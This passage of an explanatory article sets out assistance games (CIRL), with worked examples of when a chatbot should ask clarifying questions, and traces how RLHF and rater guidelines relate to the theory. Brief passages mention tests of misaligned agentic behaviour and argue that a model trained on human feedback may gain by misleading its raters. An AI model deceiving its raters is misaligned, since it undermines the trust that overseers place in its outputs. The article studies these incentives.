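# Assistance games and preference uncertainty in deployed chatbots

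## What an assistance game is, and how a chatbot is trained

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot observe. The two share one score, which depends on the goal, and the machine has to infer the goal from what the person says and does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They meant it for designing machines that stay helpful and safe even though nobody can fully specify what people want. The machine sometimes does best by asking a question, watching for a while, or deferring (leaving a decision to the person). These behaviors follow from its uncertainty about the goal, so no programmer has to add them.

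Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude behave much like the assistant in an assistance game. They ask what a user meant, they hedge, and they hand decisions back. But developers build chatbots using text prediction, example conversations, human ratings and written guidelines, and any of these could produce a clarifying question without an assistance game. Working out whether the theory explains these habits requires being precise about what it contains and how a chatbot comes to behave as it does.

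### The definition

The standard definition of an assistance game comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which aimed to repair an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning. The older technique observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function (the scoring rule) that the behaviour seems to maximise. Its obvious flaw is that a robot could adopt that reward function as its own. After watching someone head for the coffee machine every morning, the robot could try to get coffee for itself, when it should be fetching coffee for the person. A subtler flaw is that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if alone, gives a poor lesson in making coffee. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare beans are, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

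Putting both parties into one game deals with both flaws. The 2016 paper has a human and a robot; for a chatbot, read user and assistant. The game consists of:

- a set of states, s. For a chatbot a state would be the conversation so far, plus any files the assistant is working on;
- two sets of actions, one for each player. The user sends messages, and the assistant replies, asks, or runs a tool;
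- transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a_user, a_assistant), which give the chance of each next state after both players act;
- reward parameters, θ, which stay fixed throughout and which only the user observes;
- a reward function, R(s, a_user, a_assistant; θ), which pays both players the same amount at every step;
- a common prior, P₀(s, θ), meaning a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters that both players know;
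- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. The user sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. The best pair of policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) maximises the expected value of the discounted sum Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_user, a_assistant; θ).

Almost anything that specifies what the user wants can serve as θ. For a coding task, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

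The shared reward is the most important part of this definition. The assistant's reward depends on θ, which it cannot observe, so it has reason to learn about θ. The user's reward depends on what the assistant does next, so the user may have reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that neither incentive has to appear in the reward function as a separate goal.

In their version both players move simultaneously, unlike in a chat. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) fits a chat more closely, because the human moves first and the robot responds after seeing the move. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers players who each see only part of the world. The theory is still unfinished in basic respects. The first learning algorithms with proven efficiency for assistance games that the same two players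 repeat many times came only in July 2026, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues). The benchmark for their guarantee is a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly like T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

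### What the assistant faces once the user's behaviour is fixed

With two players, each player's best policy depends on the other's. The problem becomes simpler if we assume the user follows a fixed policy π(a | s, θ), which gives the probability that the user takes action a for every state s and every θ. The user is then part of the assistant's environment, and the assistant is the only decision-maker.

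The remaining problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem where part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) set up the problem in this form two years before CIRL. It describes one ordinary decision problem for each goal the user might have, all with the same states. At the start of an episode, the assistant enters one of these problems without knowing which. The user's actions are its evidence about which one it is in. The assistant can also do nothing on its turn, which matters whenever help might get in the way.

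The 2016 paper also gives a more general reduction, in which the user can choose a policy too. It replaces both players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see and gives each a rule to follow. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, with at most as many hidden states as the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. To choose its next move, the assistant therefore needs only the current state and its belief, meaning its probability distribution over θ, and not the rest of the history.

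This describes the best that two players could do if they had agreed on everything beforehand. Computers can solve the POMDP exactly only for small problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that programming both sides is "clearly infeasible in reality", and no one gives a chatbot's users a policy to follow. An assistant for real people therefore needs a user model, which predicts what a user with given reward parameters will say or do.

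The user model enters through Bayes' rule. If b(θ) is the assistant's belief before the user acts, then after action a the new belief is

b⁺(θ) = π(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′),

where the sum runs over every candidate θ′. Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and types "clean this up". The assistant gives probability 0.7 to the reading "tidy the formatting" and 0.3 to "remove the duplicate rows". The user then adds that there is far too much in the file. If the user model puts the chance of that remark at 10% for people who want formatting and 50% for people who want rows removed, the two products are 0.07 and 0.15, and the belief in the second reading climbs from 0.3 to about 0.68. One offhand remark has reversed the order of the readings, and it did so only because of the two percentages in the user model.

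A small block-building game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how much a robot's success can depend on its user model. The robot helps a person build one of two Tetris shapes. At a certain point, adding a block at the side is the only sensible move for the first shape and one of two equally sensible moves for the second. If the robot models the person as simply building, seeing the side block can at most double its odds on the first shape, so a belief b that the person wants that shape can rise no higher than 2b/(1 + b). When the person does want the first shape but the robot's starting belief is 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33 and the robot finishes the wrong shape. No move by the person can prevent this if the starting belief is below a third. If the robot instead models the person as choosing moves partly to send a signal, the same side block can be enough to show it which shape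 the person wants.

People do have reason to send such signals. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples then considers every value between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, with a mean of 1/6. It has nothing more to learn, so it should act as if θ were exactly 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected worth of 75, compared with 50 for the even mix, so the robot makes staples.

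A person with θ = 0.49 who worked alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make the even mix, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly one half. An assistant that assumes each of its user's actions is the most efficient step towards the goal will misread a user like this.

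### When a question is worth asking

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, turned the model into a general proposal for AI in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The proposal rests on three principles, which Russell restates in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. These principles are instructions to developers, who could follow them in many ways, and assistance games are the precise version.

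The essay also makes a technical point that is easy to pass over. Uncertainty about the goal changes nothing if no further evidence can arrive. The assistant can then average over the possible goals and pursue the average as though it were certain, which is what the robot with 90 staples did. Only when the person can still supply information at what Russell calls "run-time", while the machine is in use, does uncertainty produce new behaviour. (The off-switch game applies the same logic to a person's power to shut the machine down.)

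For example, suppose a user has asked only to clean up a spreadsheet, and the two readings of the request have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance.

Acting immediately on the likelier reading yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 on average. If the user answers reliably, asking first always leads to the right action and yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 after the penalty for asking, so the assistant should ask. The value of information is the expected gain from learning the answer, before subtracting that penalty. Here it is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so asking is better whenever the penalty is below 0.6. In general, if the likelier reading has probability p, asking is better when the penalty is below 2(1 − p). An assistant that is 95% sure therefore gains nothing by asking when the penalty is 0.1.

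Suppose instead that the user can correct a mistake. If the assistant tidies the formatting when the user wanted rows removed, the user can see this, say so, and get the right result, but the extra round subtracts 0.2 from its value. Acting without asking then yields 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94. This is more than the 0.9 from asking, so the assistant should go ahead. Asking would be better only if it subtracted less than 0.06, compared with 0.6 before, because it now avoids only a 30% chance of losing 0.2.

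An assistance game favours asking when the possible readings of a request are about equally likely, when a mistake would be serious or permanent, and when answering takes the user little effort. A chatbot that asked about everything would be playing the game badly, and the number of questions a chatbot asks is a poor measure of how well it handles uncertainty.

The repair calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake. If users catch only half of such mistakes and the rest score −1, acting yields 0.67 and asking is again better than acting. Users would have to catch about 93% of mistakes for acting to be the better choice. The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If users misunderstand the question and give the wrong answer 30% of the time, a reply in favour of the less likely reading only makes the two readings equally likely, so the question has no value. A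 chatbot can also act on the likelier reading, state its assumption and offer the alternative, which makes mistakes easier to notice and repair.

### How developers make a chatbot

The usual description of how a chatbot is built includes none of this arithmetic. It starts with pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each next piece from what comes before. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models among the training data. The resulting network can continue almost any document, including a transcript in which one person asks for help and another gives it, but it has no settled tendency to take the helper's role.

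Supervised fine-tuning supplies that tendency. The developer collects example conversations with good replies and trains the network to imitate them. The network is still trained to predict text, but the text now comes from these examples. If they include clarifying questions in certain situations, the network learns to produce such questions in similar situations. It can do this without estimating the benefits and drawbacks of a question.

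The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The network produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a single score. Commonly, if two replies' scores differ by d, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one in a fraction 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of comparisons, or about 73% for a one-point difference. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well, usually with a penalty for departing too far from the fine-tuned version.

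Suppose the people comparing responses see "clean this up" next to two finished spreadsheets, and 70% of them prefer the one with tidy formatting. The reward model learns to score that one about 0.85 points higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards tidying the formatting for everyone, including the 30% who wanted something else. The disagreement was evidence that the request was ambiguous, but the reward model represents it as a fixed difference between two scores. In an assistance game, the assistant would keep the 70% and 30% as probabilities about what the user wants, and update them based on what the user does in the conversation.

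RLHF can still teach a chatbot to ask questions if the people comparing replies prefer a question to a finished spreadsheet that may be wrong. Whether they do depends on their instructions and their patience. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual set-up discourages asking because it uses a single-turn reward, which scores only the next reply, and a question is useful only after the user has answered it. This is a good argument about incentives, but we can't infer from it how often chatbots actually ask, since raters may well give credit for a sensible question.

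The textbook sequence is a simplification, because developers mix the stages and people no longer supply all the judgments. Anthropic says it still pays crowd workers for "preference selection", but that everything after pretraining aims to produce an assistant that matches the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should think and behave. Several developers now publish behaviour guidelines of this kind. Anthropic's 2023 post *Claude's Constitution* presented the idea as an alternative to letting values emerge implicitly from large amounts of human feedback. More recently, Claude has used the constitution to write training conversations and replies, and to rank possible replies, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

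Training material can also affect behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Researchers at Anthropic found that training on a small set of chat transcripts, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, reduced misaligned behaviour to zero in tests where the model faced a dilemma itself and acted on its own through software tools. They also trained on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. These resembled ordinary pretraining text and contained no example replies, yet they improved the model's conduct, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. A habit like asking questions may therefore come from training material that contains no questions. OpenAI also seems to work on alignment at several stages of training. For its GPT-6 Astra model, it reports alignment improvements at points from the make-up of the pretraining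 data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning.

The last layer is the system prompt, instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's first message. It changes behaviour without changing the network. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, it found that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic mostly dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its claude.ai site, and left changes to training for later models. When a chatbot on a website asks a clarifying question, the cause could likewise be a recent addition to its system prompt.

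### Three claims about influence

People who say that assistance games are behind modern chatbots may mean that the theory influenced how chatbot designers thought about the problem, that it supplied a training method, or that it explains how chatbots behave. On the third reading, chatbots ask questions, hedge and defer when a player in an assistance game would, and for the same reasons. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and each requires different evidence.

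Evidence that assistance games influenced the ideas behind chatbot training has to come from citations in the papers that introduced the training techniques, statements by the techniques' designers, and the careers of people who moved from one project to the next. Dates also matter, because a paper cannot have influenced an idea that came before it. Resemblance is weak evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, Bayesian updating and the value of information are all older than assistance games, and two lines of work that draw on them will look related even if neither borrowed from the other.

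To show that the theory supplied a training method, one would need a description of training with four elements: a hidden θ that differs from one user to the next; a user who responds to the assistant, either a real person or a language model simulating one; a reward that depends on θ and on how the whole exchange turns out; and an assistant that the developer optimised against all of this. Laidlaw and colleagues used all four to train an assistant for building houses in the video game Minecraft, so the standard can be met. For chatbots, Lawrence Chan discusses the connection in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, which looks back on Chan's work on a variant of the game in which people are still discovering their own preferences. Chan calls the reward-model training that had become the default by 2022 a "much cruder form" of what that work and CIRL had proposed,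 with no human acting alongside the AI and no explicit account of people's uncertainty about what they want. Calling it a "form" of those proposals gives some support to the claim that the theory influenced ideas, but the missing elements count against the claim that it supplied the training method.

The claim about behaviour is the hardest to settle, because behaviour alone is weak evidence of what produced it. Fern and colleagues acknowledged that simpler solutions, engineered for each task, would also have worked in place of their own assistants, one of which offered computer users shortcuts to the folder they were looking for. A clarifying question in a transcript is equally consistent with a calculation over beliefs and with imitation of an example conversation. A pattern across many cases would distinguish the two. If a chatbot follows the logic of the game, it should ask about the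 spreadsheet when a mistake would be permanent but not when the user can easily undo it, even if the request is worded identically. It should also ask less as one reading of the request becomes more likely than the others, and as questions become more of a burden. A chatbot that had only learned that vague requests call for questions would ask equally often in all these cases.

Even a perfect match would support only the weaker version of the claim, that the chatbot behaves as if it were playing the game. Training examples chosen by sensible people could produce the same pattern, because such people also weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake. The stronger version is that something in the network represents a belief about the user's goal and that this belief causes the question. To test it, researchers would have to change the belief inside the network and see whether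 the questions change too, or remove the relevant guidelines and examples from training and see whether the chatbot still asks them.

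## The case that training from human feedback descends from assistance games

RLHF took its modern form in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's choices between short video clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as one that could be seen as "a specific instance" of CIRL, in which the human may take part only by stating preferences. If that is right, every chatbot trained with RLHF is the product of a restricted assistance game.

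That sentence describes one method as a special case of another, which is a mathematical claim that holds up fairly well. The claim that training from human feedback descends from assistance games is historical, and it is weaker.

### How the 2017 method fits the definition

In the 2017 experiments, the learning agent never saw the score of the game it was playing. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Three processes ran in parallel. A reward model learned to fit all the choices collected so far. The agent practised, using reinforcement learning to maximise the reward that the model predicted. Software sent pairs of clips from that practice to a person.

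With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score across eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, without writing a reward function for the task.

Most parts of an assistance game have a counterpart here. The reward parameters θ represent what the person wants the agent to do. The person's only actions are to prefer one of two clips, call them equal, or decline to compare them. For the user model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time and otherwise favour the clip with more total reward, more reliably as the difference in reward grows. Under this model, a person picks a clip whose total reward is one point higher about 71% of the time.

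The following year, three of the same researchers helped write a broader research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise it. They described CIRL as "a formal model of reward modeling". They thought it left out important practical details, but credited it with two insights that also motivated their plan. One was that developers can build an agent to optimise a reward it never observes directly. The other was that much of the difficulty lies in finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they intend.

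This is the best documentary evidence for the view, because the designers of a training method credit assistance games by name. One of them, Jan Leike, who co-wrote both papers, was also well placed to act on the idea. At the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, he took over the OpenAI team that had brought RLHF to language models.

### What the restriction removes

In reward learning, a system first estimates what a person wants and then acts on that estimate. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions. The human and the assistant first communicate without changing anything else in the world, and then the communication stops and the assistant acts alone. Shah was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group, when the paper was written.

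The second phase is a case of Russell's point that uncertainty changes nothing when no more evidence can arrive. An assistant that ends the first phase with belief b(θ) wants a policy that maximises

Σ_θ b(θ) · E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t; θ)],

where b stays fixed from then on. This is the same as maximising

E[Σ γᵗ R̄(s_t, a_t)], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ).

R̄ is a single, known reward function. The assistant can discard its belief, keep R̄, and lose nothing. That is reward learning.

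Reward learning rules out some plans that the unrestricted assistance game allows, because all of its questions come before its actions. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies need the same crust. A robot in an assistance game can make the crust, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A reward-learning robot must either wait idly until she returns or guess, and if the three fillings are equally likely, it guesses right a third of the time. An assistant told to "clean up" a spreadsheet faces a similar choice. It could back up the file and check it for errors, which every reading of the request calls for, before asking which reading the user meant.

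Making the crust also leaves every pie possible. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) covers games where the assistant has to act first and learns the true reward only later. The best policy in these games balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards afterwards. An assistant maximising R̄ has no reason to do this, since it expects to learn nothing more.

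The restriction also leads to worse questions. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn everything about its owner's preferences. It asks what time the owner likes dinner, what colour to paint the house, and where the owner would want to hide if Martians landed. Each answer reveals something about θ. A robot that chose its questions and actions together would postpone the Martian question until a landing looked likely, because the answer is unlikely to affect anything it will do.

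Finally, the assistant can no longer learn while the person is doing the task. A robot in the full game might notice someone gathering ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. In Shah's version of reward learning, the robot watches one whole baking session and helps only with the next.

Alternating between the phases doesn't solve this. Shah and colleagues considered a system that repeatedly spends ten steps learning about the reward and then ten steps acting. Such a system still can't plan its actions around answers it will get later, or choose its questions based on which answers the plan needs. The 2017 method worked similarly, with comparisons arriving throughout training.

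A chatbot trained with RLHF may still be able to do some of these things. Shah separates how developers train a system from what the trained system does, and says that learning from human feedback could produce a system that acts as if it were in an assistance game. For example, raters might reward an assistant that does the shared preparation first and then asks.

RLHF involves two sets of people whose wishes are unknown. During training, they are the raters, whose preferences the reward model estimates. During a conversation, it is the user, who wants something specific. Christiano and colleagues' remark about CIRL applies to training. By the time a user types "clean this up", that game has reached its second phase, and the user is not a player in it. If the chatbot asks a question, the only explanation within the training game is that similar questions scored well. The 2017 remark does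 not settle whether the chatbot is also playing a second game with this user.

### A belief compared with a fitted reward

The 2017 method was closer to an assistance game than the usual method for training chatbots is. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual method as two separate steps, so the reward model is finished before reinforcement learning begins.

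| | Assistance game | 2017 method | RLHF for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown quantity | One user's θ | What the task description asks for | What raters tend to prefer |
| Evidence | Anything the user says or does | Choices between clips | Choices between replies |
| Timing of evidence | Throughout the interaction | Throughout training | Before reinforcement learning begins |
| What the learner stores | A probability for each θ | Several reward models | One reward model |
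| Reason to ask | The answer is worth more than the bother | The reward models disagree | Questions scored well in training |
| What it maximises | Expected reward, allowing for later answers | Average score from the reward models | Score from the reward model |

The several reward models in the middle column were a rough substitute for a belief. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, so that they would tend to differ where there was little evidence. To choose what to show people next, the software drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those where the models' predictions varied most.

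But this uncertainty affected only what the raters saw. When the agent acted, it maximised the average of the three models' scores. Suppose the models score one action higher than another by 2, 1.5 and −1 points. The average difference is about 0.83, and the agent behaves as it would if all three models had given 0.83. In an assistance game, that disagreement could be a reason to wait or to choose an action that is easier to reverse.

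Choosing comparisons by disagreement didn't always help either, and some tasks went better when the researchers chose comparisons at random. They called the disagreement method "a crude approximation" and wrote that the ideal would be to choose each query by its expected value of information, which they left to future work. They did not explain the poor results in detail, but one plausible reason is that a comparison can produce a lot of disagreement without being useful to resolve. For example, the predictions of three reward models may differ sharply on which of two falls is worse, but the answer makes little difference if the trained robot will hardly ever fall.

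Asking better questions would also have saved little money. The researchers estimated that, for an Atari game, a day of computing cost about $25 and 5,000 comparisons, paid at the US minimum wage, cost about $36. They concluded that reducing the cost of human feedback further already brought diminishing returns.

Collecting feedback throughout training mattered more. When the researchers used only comparisons gathered at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. They took this as evidence that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. A chatbot developer can do this by collecting new comparisons and repeating the training cycle. But during a conversation, no reward model is updated with what the user says.

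Chatbot RLHF may also fall short of the best solution to the *restricted* game, because comparisons record how many people prefer something but not how much it matters to them. For example, deleting what look like duplicate rows might have a value of 1 for 70% of users but −10 for the other 30%, because it destroys records they need. Leaving the rows alone has a value of 0 for everyone, and asking first subtracts 0.1.

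- In the full assistance game, the assistant asks. It deletes the rows for the 70% and leaves them for the rest, which yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 on average.
- In the restricted game, it can no longer ask, so it compares averages. Deleting yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so it leaves the rows alone and gets 0.
- If raters choose between the two finished spreadsheets as users would, 70% pick deletion. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the majority's choice, which is worth −2.3.

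A thoughtful rater would avoid this result by considering the users who need those records, or by preferring a reply that asks a clarifying question. The good behaviour would then come from the rater's judgement and the instructions the rater was given.

### Where the method came from

Most of the sources that Christiano and colleagues credited are older than CIRL. They wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. By their account, Akrour's group had also learned a reward from people's comparisons and optimised it, but in small problems where the reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features. The 2017 paper scaled this approach up to deep neural networks and harder tasks. It also had people compare short clips instead of whole attempts, which let them make about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than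 ten times as many hours.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* collected comparisons in a way that followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which applied Bayesian inference to a person's choices between trajectories to work out what that person wanted. Fern and Tadepalli also co-wrote *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, the 2014 forerunner of CIRL. RLHF and assistance games are therefore connected, but through people who were working on both problems before CIRL existed.

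The 2017 method most resembles an assistance game in its use of value of information, but for that idea Christiano and colleagues cited Akrour's 2012 paper and a 2016 workshop paper on agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models that express uncertainty, so that an agent could seek the most informative feedback and defer to a human when unsure. These are classic assistance-game behaviours, but they cited work on active learning and on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

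The remark about CIRL comes after the discussion of these predecessors, and the description of the algorithm doesn't depend on it. It reads like a classification made after the method was developed. Russell's broader warnings may have had more influence. The introduction cites his 2016 *Scientific American* article, among other works, for the concern that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from ours.

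Paul Christiano later explained the motivation for this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which dates Christiano's first post on the topic to 2015, the year before CIRL. Christiano reasoned that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train it to produce actions they rate highly, rather than try to write down a formal human utility function. Most machine learning researchers at the time thought that training on such expensive evaluations was impractical, and Christiano wanted to show that it could work so that people would move on to its deeper problems.

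The post never mentions CIRL or assistance games. This is weak evidence against their influence, since Christiano was answering critics who thought RLHF had done harm, so Christiano had no particular reason to say where the idea came from. CIRL's date is better evidence, because it came too late to have suggested the basic strategy to Christiano, though it could have shaped how Christiano's co-authors thought about the method. Christiano also thinks other people would increasingly have had reason to develop RLHF anyway, which makes any single influence less important.

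Later work rarely acknowledges the connection. Lambert and colleagues found "little mention" in the RLHF literature of inverse reinforcement learning, which CIRL builds on, even though learning a reward from behaviour is closely related to fitting a reward model. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF.

CIRL and RLHF are better described as two attempts to fix the same older idea. Lawrence Chan, in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, recalls a naive plan that people discussed before large language models, which was to use inverse reinforcement learning to extract human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues responded to problems with this plan by making the person an active partner. Christiano and colleagues objected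 to inverse reinforcement learning for a different reason, which was that people cannot demonstrate many of the things they want. For example, it is hard for anyone to steer a one-legged robot through a backflip, though almost anyone can recognise one.

Researchers on both sides have also treated the two approaches as competitors. Leike and colleagues discuss CIRL in a chapter on alternatives to their own proposal. Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained the Minecraft assistant, present assistance games as a way to avoid RLHF's drawbacks and sketch how developers might replace RLHF with them. They argue, for example, that an assistant scored on the user's true goal has no incentive to deceive, whereas one scored on human feedback may gain by misleading the people who give it.

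### The people who moved

Ideas can spread through people without being cited. Pieter Abbeel, one of four co-authors on the CIRL paper, was working at OpenAI when the 2017 paper came out. This gave the theory a direct route into the lab at the relevant time, though the 2017 paper thanks nine people for reading drafts and no CIRL author is among them. Of the other three, Anca Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, stayed in academia, and AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as about to join the faculty at MIT. Russell was still publishing from Berkeley in July 2026, when he co-authored the learning algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who all listed Berkeley as their affiliation.

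The Center for Human-Compatible AI reported in *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) that Shah had moved to DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. On TalkRL, Shah still held that AI systems should reason as the assistance model recommends, learning about the goal and acting on it in one process, and planned to keep pushing for this in projects at DeepMind. But Shah did not plan to do more research on the mathematics, which Shah had come to see as a less valuable use of time. This is fairly direct evidence that the theory influenced how someone at a leading laboratory thought about assistants, but not evidence about how RLHF began, since Shah and Dragan both arrived after OpenAI had applied the method to language models in 2019.

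Even if RLHF clearly descended from assistance games, that would explain only part of how chatbots behave. Christiano wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well" as RLHF. In a reply to a critic of the post, he added that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. If so, a chatbot's habit of asking questions may come more from the people who wrote its example conversations than from those who compared its replies.

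## The case that clarifying questions come from guidelines and example conversations

About a year before ChatGPT came out, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described their goal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote that a helpful assistant should ask relevant follow-up questions when it needs more information. OpenAI and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, gave similar advice to the people who wrote or rated replies for them.

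These documents suggest a simpler explanation than the assistance game. The chatbots learned to ask clarifying questions from people who were following instructions to write such questions as examples or to rate them highly. The instructions are well documented, but there is less evidence that they caused the behaviour.

### Instructions to writers and raters

Anthropic's first version of the assistant was a pretrained network with no further training. Askell and colleagues put a 4,600-word prompt in front of whatever the user typed, and the network continued the pattern of the prompt's 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful AI. Two of the researchers had written these conversations "in an ad hoc manner" before building any tests.

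None of the 14 example conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The researchers attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. A habit of asking clarifying questions could extend beyond the examples in the same way.

The researchers also developed a way to remove the prompt, which they called context distillation. They trained a copy of the network, without the prompt, to give every possible next word the same probability that the original gave it with the prompt. The copy then responded in the manner of the 14 conversations without needing them in a prompt.

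OpenAI relied more on hired labour. It employed about 40 contractors to write example replies and rank the model's outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors marked as ambiguous 5.1% of the prompts used for example replies and 7.9% of those used for rankings. If those shares held throughout the training data, that would be roughly 650 and 2,600 prompts. The contractors also marked 7.9% of prompts in the test set as unclear in intent, a slightly different label.

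The contractors were supposed to infer what the user wanted as best they could, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. If they skipped those prompts, the training data lacked the requests for which a clarifying question would have been most useful. OpenAI's instructions for the final tests counted it as helpful to ask for clarification when a request was "too confusing" and to explain what was confusing. They also counted it as helpful to answer the question a user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. A contractor following these instructions would usually prefer a good guess to a question. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, so the ones for the final tests are only a rough guide to what contractors read during training.

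OpenAssistant's rule was much stricter. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations for a public dataset. Volunteers playing the assistant were told to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear, and not to answer if the answer could conflict with another reading of the request. Taken literally, this means asking what "clean this up" means even when one reading is 95% likely and a mistake would be trivial to fix, whereas an assistance game would often favour going ahead.

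But OpenAssistant also told the volunteers who played the user not to write prompts without a clear request, and other volunteers could flag prompts that broke this rule as inappropriate. So OpenAssistant, like OpenAI, told people how to handle ambiguity but kept much of it out of the data.

### How an instruction becomes a habit

Suppose 100 example conversations begin with requests like "clean this up", and the writers ask a question in 30 of them. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that came next. The average penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, so the network learns to ask about 30% of the time. If the writers asked more often when a file looked irreplaceable, the network can learn that pattern too.

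When writers disagree about whether to ask a question, the network that imitates them chooses more or less at random. A player in an assistance game, given the same belief and the same penalty for asking, would always make the same choice unless asking and not asking were exactly tied.

Reinforcement learning can then push the habit to an extreme. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned network. Leaving aside an extra term that protected its general language skills, the ideal solution to this problem gives each reply y to a prompt x the probability

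π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

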